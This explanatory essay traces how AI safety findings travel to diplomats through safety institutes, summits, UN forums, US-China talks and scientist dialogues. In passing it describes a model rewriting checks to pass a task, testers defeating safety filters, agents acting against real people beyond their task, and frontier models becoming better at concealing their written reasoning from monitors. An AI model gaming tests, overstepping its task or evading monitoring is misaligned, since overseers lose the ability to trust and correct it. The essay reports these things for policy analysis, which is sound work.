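# How technical AI safety knowledge reaches international negotiations

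## What has to travel from AI researchers to diplomats, and by which routes?

Technical AI safety knowledge consists of findings about what AI systems can do, how they misbehave, and how well tests and safeguards work. Researchers in AI companies, universities, non-profit groups and government laboratories produce it. Diplomats need it because states now negotiate about AI at summits, at the United Nations, in the G7 group of wealthy democracies, and between the United States and China. Few of the people at those meetings could test an AI system or recognize a badly run test. They rely on what others tell them, often in a page or two that has already passed through several people.

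Most of the findings concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most come from evaluations, which are structured tests of a system's abilities, behaviour or safeguards.

### Three kinds of finding

Some findings measure what a model can do. A tester might give a model a hundred known flaws in old software and count how many it can exploit without help. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review that ends by proposing a binding treaty, note that changing the wording of a task can shift scores significantly. They also pass on a warning from the researcher Luca Righetti about interpreting scores. A model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that one respect, but one that passes may still not be dangerous, because answering questions about biology falls far short of helping a novice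 build a weapon.

Other findings describe things a model does without being told to. For example, a tester might ask a model to repair a program until it passes a set of checks, and find that in three runs out of a hundred the model rewrites the checks instead. This is a finding about alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. It is hard to report briefly because saying that the model cheats is too strong, and saying that it doesn't is false.

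The remaining kind of knowledge is evidence on whether safeguards work. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse requests for help with poisons, and testers spend a week trying to persuade it to help, recording how often they succeed. If they never succeed, they have shown only that the safeguard withstood a week of their attempts, not that it is secure. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has said evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

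In all three cases, the conditions of the test and the doubts about it are part of the finding, and they take the longest to explain.

### Where states negotiate

A negotiating table is any meeting at which states agree on a text or a joint arrangement about AI, binding or not. Five matter most here, and so far none of them has produced a binding rule. (A treaty on AI does exist, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, but it came from a different body and deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.)

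The best-known forum is the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in South Korea, France and, in February 2026, India. The next will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). A summit can issue a declaration, collect voluntary promises from governments and companies, and commission work. It has no permanent membership and cannot enforce its declarations.

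The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a United Nations meeting open to every member state. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, with participants from more than 170 countries, and will meet again in New York in 2027. The United Nations describes it as a forum for sharing practices and building common understanding, and says it is not a regulatory or enforcement body.

The G7 is smaller and can agree on wording faster. In 2023, its governments produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI through the Hiroshima Process. Developers choose whether to follow them.

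Another route is the network of safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI and advise their governments, whatever their official names. Ten members (Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) formed the network in November 2024. China is not a member. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) that the network had dropped the word "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members can agree on how to test, but the network has no say over which results should stop a model's release. The members' first joint guidance, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises, covers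 topics such as choosing the right benchmark and making two laboratories' results comparable.

China and the United States talk directly. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Before their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments could legally agree on anything, including a treaty, but politics limits what they will agree to. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in November the two presidents still disagreed, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects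 global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### The routes, and four steps they share

Findings reach diplomats by several routes. Safety institutes report to their own governments and to one another. Advisers bring knowledge with them, as do secondees (experts whose employers lend them temporarily to a government or international body). Scientists also share findings in unofficial dialogues, often called Track 2, where experts from rival countries meet without speaking for their governments. Companies brief ministers about their own models. Scientific panels write assessments, which summarise existing research for governments without recommending policies. The main assessments are the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, and the reports of the United Nations' scientific panel of 40 experts.

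Every route requires the same four steps. Someone produces a finding, someone selects it from the many that could have filled the same briefing, someone puts it into plain language, and negotiators write it, or something derived from it, into a text that every party will accept.

An invented example shows what can go wrong between researchers and diplomats. A safety institute tests whether a new model would help an amateur plan work with a dangerous virus. With the developer's filter on, the model gives usable help on 4 of 200 requests. After the testers spend ten days looking for ways around the filter, it gives usable help on 62 of 200. The testers caution that nobody did any laboratory work, so the test shows what the model writes, not what an amateur could do with it. They add that wording the requests differently might change either number.

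The study's findings are already incomplete because the testers had time to work only in English. Nobody knows how well the filter handles other languages.

Next, an official with room for one line about the model picks the 4 in 200, partly because it describes the model as the public will use it and partly because the method behind the 62 is secret. The secrecy is a real constraint. Canada's safety institute, in a piece that AISI describes, argues for as much openness as possible about tests but would withhold details such as how to get past a model's protections.

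A speechwriter then turns "4 in 200" into "the model's safeguards block dangerous requests", dropping both the number and the cautions. In the negotiations, one delegation objects to the word "dangerous" and another wants credit for its industry. The agreed sentence reads, "We welcome the progress developers have made on safety." Each person along the way made a defensible choice, but a minister who signs the text doesn't know that ten days of work undid the filter.

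A delegation that wanted strict rules could just as easily make the opposite error. It might cite the 62, leave out the caution about laboratory work, and tell other delegations that the model will help an amateur build a biological weapon one time in three. Righetti's warning applies directly to that claim.

Both versions are examples of distortion, a change in a finding's meaning on the way to a decision. This can happen through omission (the 62 disappears), lost uncertainty (the cautions disappear) or reframing (a test result becomes a compliment to developers). Secrecy, lack of space and the search for wording everyone can sign are enough to cause distortion, even without bad faith.

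Capture occurs when an interested party controls which evidence is produced, chosen or believed. In the example, the model's developer might have allowed the institute two days of access instead of ten, forbidden attempts to get round the filter, or written the official's one-line summary. Every number in the briefing could still be accurate, which makes capture harder to detect than distortion. A reader can find distortion by comparing the final text with the original study, but if an inconvenient test was never run, there are no results to compare the text with.

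### Credible, relevant, legitimate

Research on scientific advice, most of it about the environment, suggests what good evidence would need in order to be used. Later writers cite *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a journal article by David Cash and colleagues that drew on more than 30 case studies. A companion working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), gives fuller definitions of three requirements for advice. It must be credible, meaning that its users find it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It must be relevant to the choice they face (the paper's word is "salient"), which includes arriving at the right time. It must also be legitimate, meaning that they see the process behind it as fair, unbiased and respectful of their concerns.

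Cash and colleagues explain why all three are needed, starting with a simple case. With one scientist and one decision maker, the only difficulty is relevance, because the scientist may answer a question the decision maker does not have. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the decision maker must choose whom to believe. If there is a second decision maker, the two may quarrel over who picked the scientists and set the questions. An international negotiation has many scientists and decision makers, so it has all of these difficulties.

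Strength in two of the qualities does not make up for weakness in the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, had little effect because it answered questions the governments in the biodiversity treaty were not asking. The organisers of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put credibility first, and in its early years participants from developing countries began to object that it included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

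Steps to improve one quality can damage another. If officials help to choose the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the science. Work done without officials looks more independent but may not address the decision they have to make. Wider membership makes a process seem fairer to those it admits, but it can also spread the work over so many concerns that no audience finds its own question answered. One remedy is to separate the stages. The organisers of the US National Assessment of climate change first brought regional groups together to set the agenda, then left the analysis to experts.

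Negotiators who cannot check the science themselves judge its credibility by who took part, which organisation stands behind the work, and whether the procedure kept out vested interests. People judge legitimacy on similar grounds. So a seemingly technical dispute over whether to trust an institute's test may really be about whose institute it is.

The theory was drawn from fisheries, farm research and El Niño forecasts, so how well it fits AI is partly a matter of judgement. Later researchers have applied it to other fields, and *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* (2018) is one example. Two features of AI probably make the balance harder to strike. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, described both at the 2026 summit in Delhi, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance*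 (2026). First, AI researchers disagree about what to expect, perhaps more than climate scientists do, which weakens credibility. Second, studies that involve people take months and policy comes later still, while the models keep changing, so a careful finding may describe an outdated system. Bengio added that scientists find it difficult to write for policymakers and need repeated feedback from people used to working with both groups.

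### How to tell what influenced a negotiation

Negotiators seldom say which study changed their minds. Anyone who wants to trace a finding into an agreement can use three kinds of evidence.

One way to look for influence is to compare official texts. After the September 2026 meeting, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). A day later, the English version of the announcement by China's State Council used almost identical sentences, but with "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The White House had said that both leaders accepted the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese wording is a reason to doubt how far that acceptance went, but we can't tell from it whether Chinese officials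 refused the term or their translators kept to the usual one. Searching texts for scientific influence has the same weakness. If a declaration uses a phrase from a scientific report, the drafters may have taken it from the report, or both may have taken it from somewhere else. And a finding that doesn't appear in the wording may still have persuaded someone to negotiate.

Membership lists, rules, successive drafts and written comments show who had the opportunity to influence a text. The United Nations, for example, states that its panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, so the UN has no formal veto over them. But a rule does not reveal whether anyone informally pressured an author. The fewest records exist for closed talks between two governments.

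The remaining source is testimony from people who were in the room. After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Only a participant could give such an account, but this one comes from a minister on one side with an interest in showing that the trip achieved something, and it doesn't include what evidence, if any, lay behind the agreement. Scientists and advisers are no more neutral as witnesses, since most would like to think that their work made the difference.

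A claim of influence is strongest when a distinctive phrase, a dated draft and a witness with nothing to gain all support it. There is sometimes enough evidence from the summits and the United Nations to check a claim this way. For the US-China talks, the evidence so far is little more than two official summaries and what officials have chosen to tell reporters.

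## What can government safety institutes tell negotiators?

A safety institute gives a government its own evidence about AI, sometimes about an unreleased model. Without one, ministers rely on what companies tell them or on published research. But an institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access, and the ministers it works for decide what to do with the results.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the main example. The government founded it in 2023 and runs it as a directorate of the science ministry, so its testers are officials and have no regulatory powers. They also provide the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently changed its name for the second time. It is far smaller than AISI and has stopped publishing its research.

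### From a test in London to a minister's brief

AISI can get a model only with the developer's consent. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed what this voluntary system leaves uncertain. The institute may not see a new model before release or hear about incidents, and nobody has to act on its assessment of a model if it differs from the company's.

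Testers also get different degrees of access. A company may let them use the finished product as a customer would, give them a version with the safety filters off, or let them read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Some companies now let outside evaluators work inside the firm, under separate agreements. Testers who see only the finished product can't easily tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or has a filter that hides it. A minister who reads only that "the institute tested the model" doesn't learn which kind of access it had.

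By the time the AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its staff had studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. No statute lists what they may examine, so in practice they test what developers allow and ministers will fund. The danger of the work can also interrupt it. In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people, well beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October.

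The developer then receives the results and uses them to strengthen its safeguards. Inside government, AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists, according to a UK government factsheet. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. This work is useful, but foreign diplomats will probably never hear about flaws that companies fix before launch.

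Some findings do reach the public, usually in combined form. When the UK government announced the trends report, it said the institute's testers were taking longer to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time needed had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The government also said that the testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, and commented that "huge strides are being made". The report makes no policy recommendations, which protects its neutrality but leaves readers to decide which result matters.

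### The letter of 29 November 2026

Briefings for ministers are normally confidential. An exception was a four-page letter that the AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in late November 2026. He asked it to publish the letter the next day, when he was appearing before a parliamentary committee.

The institute told Burnham that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. This had brought the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute added that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was no reliable evidence they would be good enough for much more capable systems. It believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities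 could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

Burnham included the caveat when he read the conclusion to the committee. The summary of his office's press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), also expresses uncertainty, saying that we "could be approaching" a moment when AI development involves little or no human work. But in the statement prepared for reporters to quote, Burnham says without qualification that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Journalists are more likely to use this second version.

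In the same release, Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027.

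A judgement by technical staff became part of the case for a diplomatic proposal in about a day, while a scientific panel would have needed months. But the letter's main conclusion was a forecast, and none of the four guardrails depends on a test result. That may make agreement easier, since a government that doubts the forecast could still accept all of them.

Burnham's office says he drew his view from conversations with both the institute and the heads of AI companies. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter's date. We can't tell from the published record how much each source influenced him.

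### The American centre

The US institute also began with voluntary access. President Biden's administration created it inside the Commerce Department, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. Late that year, the US and British institutes jointly tested new models from both companies and published their findings.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that the US centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun asking why in August. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The Commerce Department hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after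 three months* (2026).

Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, adds that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

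Both could be right. Cash and colleagues describe a trade-off that applies here. Work done close to the White House may become more relevant to American negotiators but less credible and legitimate to everyone else. A Brazilian diplomat can't check a result that the centre doesn't publish, and has some reason to doubt one that political staff have supervised.

The centre's role in checking companies is also unclear. In September 2026 the administration announced an accord with the AI industry, and the vice president praised its preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". ABC News noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor their compliance.

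### What the renamings changed

Both institutes had "safety" in their names until 2025. That February, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its work on cyber and biological risks and its voluntary agreements with companies. But it was also told to assess foreign AI systems and guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by other governments.

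The London institute's subjects changed less than its new name suggests. It kept studying safety questions such as how AI systems misbehave and whether people can control them. For its May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, the institute's researchers interviewed 25 experts from companies, government, universities and non-profit groups about whether AI systems would become harder to audit and monitor. The clearest loss was the institute's work on bias, so a delegation whose main worry is that AI treats some ethnic groups unfairly can't expect much help from British test results.

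The American change matters more for diplomacy because the centre's instructions now include protecting American companies from foreign rules. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found that they lagged behind American models in performance and security. The finding may well be correct, but Chinese delegates have little reason to accept it from an organisation with those instructions.

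The institutes' new names also affected the words delegates could use. After June 2025, an American delegate could talk abroad about standards and measurement without contradicting anyone at home, but "AI safety" had become awkward to say. The international network of institutes dropped "safety" from its name six months later. The UK government attributed that change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but the new names in London and Washington probably contributed.

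Such effects can fade quickly. In November 2026, Burnham's office promised to put "AI safety" at the top of the G20 agenda, while the institute advising him still had "security" in its name. The American centre now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

### The network and its three joint tests

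The international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its ten members have since met in Paris, Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul. In San Diego, in December 2025, Britain became coordinator and the network changed its name and mandate, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul also hosted large machine-learning conferences in those years, so the network's meetings were convenient for researchers but mostly separate from the summits where diplomats negotiate.

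Members also make agreements in pairs. Britain's AI Security Institute reports that in 2026 it agreed with its Australian counterpart to share research findings and work together on evaluation methods, and that Britain issued a joint statement with Germany on advanced AI. Burnham has since offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could matter most to governments with no testers of their own.

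The network's most concrete work has been three joint tests. These matter to negotiators because if two institutes run the same test on the same model and get different results, each delegation can cite the result it prefers.

In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers led the first testing exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had made available for anyone to download. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it should have relied on a text it had been given. They ran the tests on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. According to the network's account, the members wrote down their methods so that they could compare them and discuss how the differences affected the results. The network published lessons about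 testing methods and did not present them as a verdict on Llama.

The second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether a model follows its safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). According to the network's later write-up, testers gave two downloadable models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. Both people and an AI model graded the answers.

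The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The AI grader's reliability also varied. The testers concluded that they needed translations suited to each culture, better-tested instructions for the AI grader, and clearer guidelines for the human graders. If a model appears less safe in Telugu than in English, the difference may therefore be partly due to the translation or the grader.

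The third exercise, which the network published at its Vancouver meeting in July 2025, tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers. It covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information (Australian Government, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The main aim was again to improve and align testing methods.

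Agents are harder to test consistently than chatbots. Suppose two institutes ask the same agent to break into the same simulated computer. One stops the agent after 30 actions and the other after 100. If the agent needs 60, the first institute reports that it cannot do the task and the second reports that it can, even though both have run their test correctly. Differences in the choice of tools, the number of attempts and the wording of the instructions can produce similar disagreements.

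Two institutes can't expect the same result from the same test unless they first agree on a long list of details, and the joint exercises largely served to identify those details. None of the exercises produced a single figure for how often institutes agree, which is what a negotiator would most like to have. The network's best-practice document of July 2026, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is useful groundwork, but it is far from the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, in which a network of institutes could order a company to pause development. An institute would need very solid measurements to defend such an order against the company and its home government.

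Negotiators also can't assume that every member of the network takes part in its joint testing. The United States, which has most of the leading developers, helped to lead the first exercise and remained a member, but the Australian government and the AI Security Institute do not list it as a participant in the second or third.

### Who can cut off the evidence?

Critics object that the institutes depend on companies for access and on ministers for their remit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri make the first point about AISI, which relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests. An institute in that position has a reason to avoid embarrassing those companies. It could do so without changing any result, by testing a sensitive subject less thoroughly or by publishing combined findings so that no company stands out.

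Events in autumn 2026 suggest that the objection is too narrow. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute before the US government had reviewed them. It wanted to ensure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a shorter explanation: "because they're American companies".

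The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request, a change The Straits Times described in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

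The restriction lasted only a few weeks, but Britain could do little about it. It began in the same week Burnham told the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the most capable AI systems. A foreign government had interrupted the supply of evidence with a request, without passing a law or giving an order. This is a risk for any country that hopes to use British findings in a negotiation with the United States.

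The institute replies that it doesn't want to be a regulator. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the Telegraph's report, it says it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. It wants to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort, working with companies and the American centre to develop good practice that could later inform formal standards. Cooperation has let the institute test frontier models for three years, and a company may show more to a partner than to a regulator.

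The Commons committee called the institute's work "invaluable" and agreed that voluntary cooperation had made it possible, but still counted the lack of legal powers over model access among ten critical gaps in Britain's framework. A law would have limited effect because most developers of the leading models are in the United States and China. Parliament could perhaps keep an untested model off the British market, but it would struggle to make a company in California hand one over before launching it elsewhere. This may be why the committee is also collecting evidence on a global convention.

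The concern that the institute depends on ministers is harder to answer. Outsiders can check some of its work, because it publishes research and other organisations use its testing software. But the letter of 29 November became public because the prime minister, who agreed with it, asked for its release. A better test of the institute's independence will be how it handles a finding that a prime minister would prefer to keep quiet, and the public may not learn whether such a finding exists.

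### A recent finding: AI is becoming harder to monitor

Diplomats could use a finding about monitoring that the institute published on 2 December 2026. Monitoring means watching what an AI agent does so that someone can stop it before it causes harm. Developers commonly give this job to another AI model, which reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (AI Security Institute, 2026) introduces the subject for general readers.

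*Loss of Oversight* warned in May that monitoring AI models by reading their written reasoning might get harder. The AI Security Institute then looked for signs of this in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. The institute's summary for a wider audience, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), explains that newer models can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when a tester asks them to. Other methods of oversight cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning.

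This means that a monitor would have less evidence if a model did misbehave, though it doesn't mean that today's models are concealing harmful plans from their developers.

The finding also depends on the access that Washington interrupted in September. The institute could track the trend because companies gave it a series of models before release. If it had missed several in a row, it might have noticed the change much later.

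No international text is known to have used the report's findings by 5 December, three days after its publication. The closest match is the first of Burnham's guardrails, that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. His office announced it two days before the report appeared, so it can't be a response to the publication, although the institute may have told him the results earlier. The guardrail is also still a British proposal. The institute has promised to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, which gives it an early chance to raise monitoring with other governments.

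## Who carries the knowledge in person?

Some governments hire AI researchers to advise their delegates, some borrow them from universities, and many rely on a diplomat who has learned the subject on the job. Experts also meet in unofficial dialogues and tell officials afterwards what they agreed. Unlike a written report, a person can answer questions and correct a delegate who misreads a test result. But an official who depends on one adviser hears only what that adviser knows and thinks worth mentioning.

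### Researchers in government

In June 2023 the British government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. He had £100 million to spend and less than five months until the Bletchley summit. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning academic at Oxford, became research director, and Jade Leung joined from OpenAI. By the taskforce's count, its researchers had a combined 50 years of experience at the frontier of AI by September and 150 by the end of October.

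After the summit, the taskforce became what is now the AI Security Institute. Leung became its chief technology officer and, in 2025, also the prime minister's AI adviser. Hogarth had invested in AI companies, so on his appointment he agreed to sell his personal holdings in any that built large general-purpose models or tools for making them safer.

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 and planned for more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists and a lead scientific adviser. It recruited many of the specialists as contract agents, whose fixed terms can total at most six years. EU staff rules bar them from handling matters in which they have a personal interest. For two years after leaving, they must tell the Commission about any new job, and the Commission can forbid one that conflicts with its interests.

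Secondees stay on the payroll of the organisation that lends them, so it matters which organisation that is. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some non-profits, but not from companies. The national experts whom EU countries lend to the European Commission mostly come from public services, which keep paying their salaries. These rules stop AI companies from lending staff by these routes. They do less to prevent indirect influence, because a non-profit that lends a researcher may depend on a donor with firm views about AI.

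Denmark made technology a formal part of its diplomacy in 2017, and more than two dozen countries have since appointed technology diplomats, according to Bjola and Kornprobst (2025) in *Studying Tech Diplomacy*. The job title is a poor guide to what a technology diplomat knows. Some negotiate about cyber security, while others, such as Austria's and Saudi Arabia's, mainly look for business and investment in Silicon Valley. Bjola and Kornprobst also doubt that a software developer, a diplomat and a chief executive can talk meaningfully to one another without some shared knowledge.

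### Diplomats or engineers?

Cyber security is a precedent, because the United Nations spent years negotiating about it with both kinds of people taking part. Lars Gjesvik of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI) and Ole Willers of Copenhagen Business School studied those talks in "Diplomacy in the age of expertise", a 2026 journal article. NUPI's *How do diplomats work with technology?* describes their method. They followed one process, the Group of Governmental Experts, which the UN convened six times from 2004. They interviewed former diplomats, collected interviews that others had given to podcasts, seminars and newspapers, and read the documents they could find. They also mapped who the negotiators were and what they had done before.

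At the start, governments hadn't settled who should lead the talks or what they were about. Russia proposed beginning in forums that normally dealt with disarmament, and the others accepted. Gjesvik calls this a strange choice that still constrains the work. Diplomats who knew about weapons clashed with technical experts, the two groups couldn't find shared terms, and the talks stalled. They progressed after the United States put more resources into the subject and found a way to adapt Cold War disarmament ideas to computer networks. Diplomats who had learned enough of the technology to translate between specialists ended up leading the talks.

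Salvi, Tiirmaa-Klaar and Lewis (2026) give a similar account in *A Handbook for the Practice of Cyber Diplomacy*. States often sent technical specialists or academics to the first two groups, but by the 2015–2017 round the leading countries had concluded that they needed people who could negotiate. *Cyber Diplomacy*, a separate article that draws on 40 interviews with diplomats and experts, also traces how diplomats gradually took over the discussions.

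The results of the talks fit this account less well. The second group, which included technical specialists, agreed on a report in 2010. The group that met in 2016 and 2017, when governments were supposedly sending better negotiators, failed to agree on one, largely because its members disagreed about how international law applies in cyberspace. A translator can do little when both sides already understand each other but want different things. The account also calls for some caution because its witnesses are former diplomats, who may be inclined to overrate the need for diplomats.

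Gjesvik and Willers think AI diplomacy is where cyber diplomacy was in the early 2000s, and Willers expects today's decisions to set the course of AI diplomacy for decades. In *New publication*, Willers (2026) argues more generally that the way an issue is first framed limits how diplomats can adapt later. That seems likely to hold for AI, where governments are still choosing between summits, the UN and bilateral talks.

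The staffing lesson from the cyber talks is harder to apply to AI. Those talks produced voluntary norms for state behavior, and a diplomat can negotiate a norm against attacking power stations without testing a network. But if an AI agreement depends on whether a model's safeguards hold up under attack, someone on each delegation has to be able to understand the test results. A few companies also hold much of the relevant knowledge.

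A good translator also has to stay in touch with the people doing the technical work. Even in cyber security, this contact is often missing. An Estonian cyber diplomat says in GovInsider's *Estonia's cyber diplomat stresses need for more 'translators'* that in most countries, the teams who respond to attacks have no idea that diplomats in New York are debating norms for cyberspace.

### How scientists write a joint statement

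Unofficial dialogues let experts try out ideas that their governments can later disown. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in one, explained their appeal in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Governments have "total deniability", and serving officials rarely have time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies of each issue.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of this kind for scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started it in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the meetings. It began as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and later became independent (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025). It finds partners for each meeting, such as the Beijing Academy of AI in 2024 and an Oxford University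 institute in 2026.

American philanthropy pays for a good part of the dialogues. Good Ventures lists two grants to the Safe AI Forum, totaling $1,167,513, that the funder Open Philanthropy recommended. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records another $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the participants who signed its statements. Most are computer scientists or specialists in AI policy. Others are retired politicians and diplomats, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed one statement, and a researcher at Anthropic signed two. The head of Singapore's AI safety institute also signed, so the dialogues are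 not strictly unofficial.

The Beijing meeting of March 2024 followed the usual order of events. On the first day, the participants discussed risks, research and possible regulation, and produced a joint statement. In it they called for "red lines", things that developers should never let an AI system do: copy or improve itself on its own, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. On the second day, they presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads.

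*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' press release, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". It names one of the executives, Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI, but none of the officials.

The timetable changed at later meetings. In Venice, policymakers joined on the second of three days and discussed with the scientists how to carry out the proposals. In London in April 2026, the participants took three days to draft and sign their statement, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The organisers publish the signed texts without the drafts, so an outsider can't tell who wrote the first version or which sentences someone insisted on removing.

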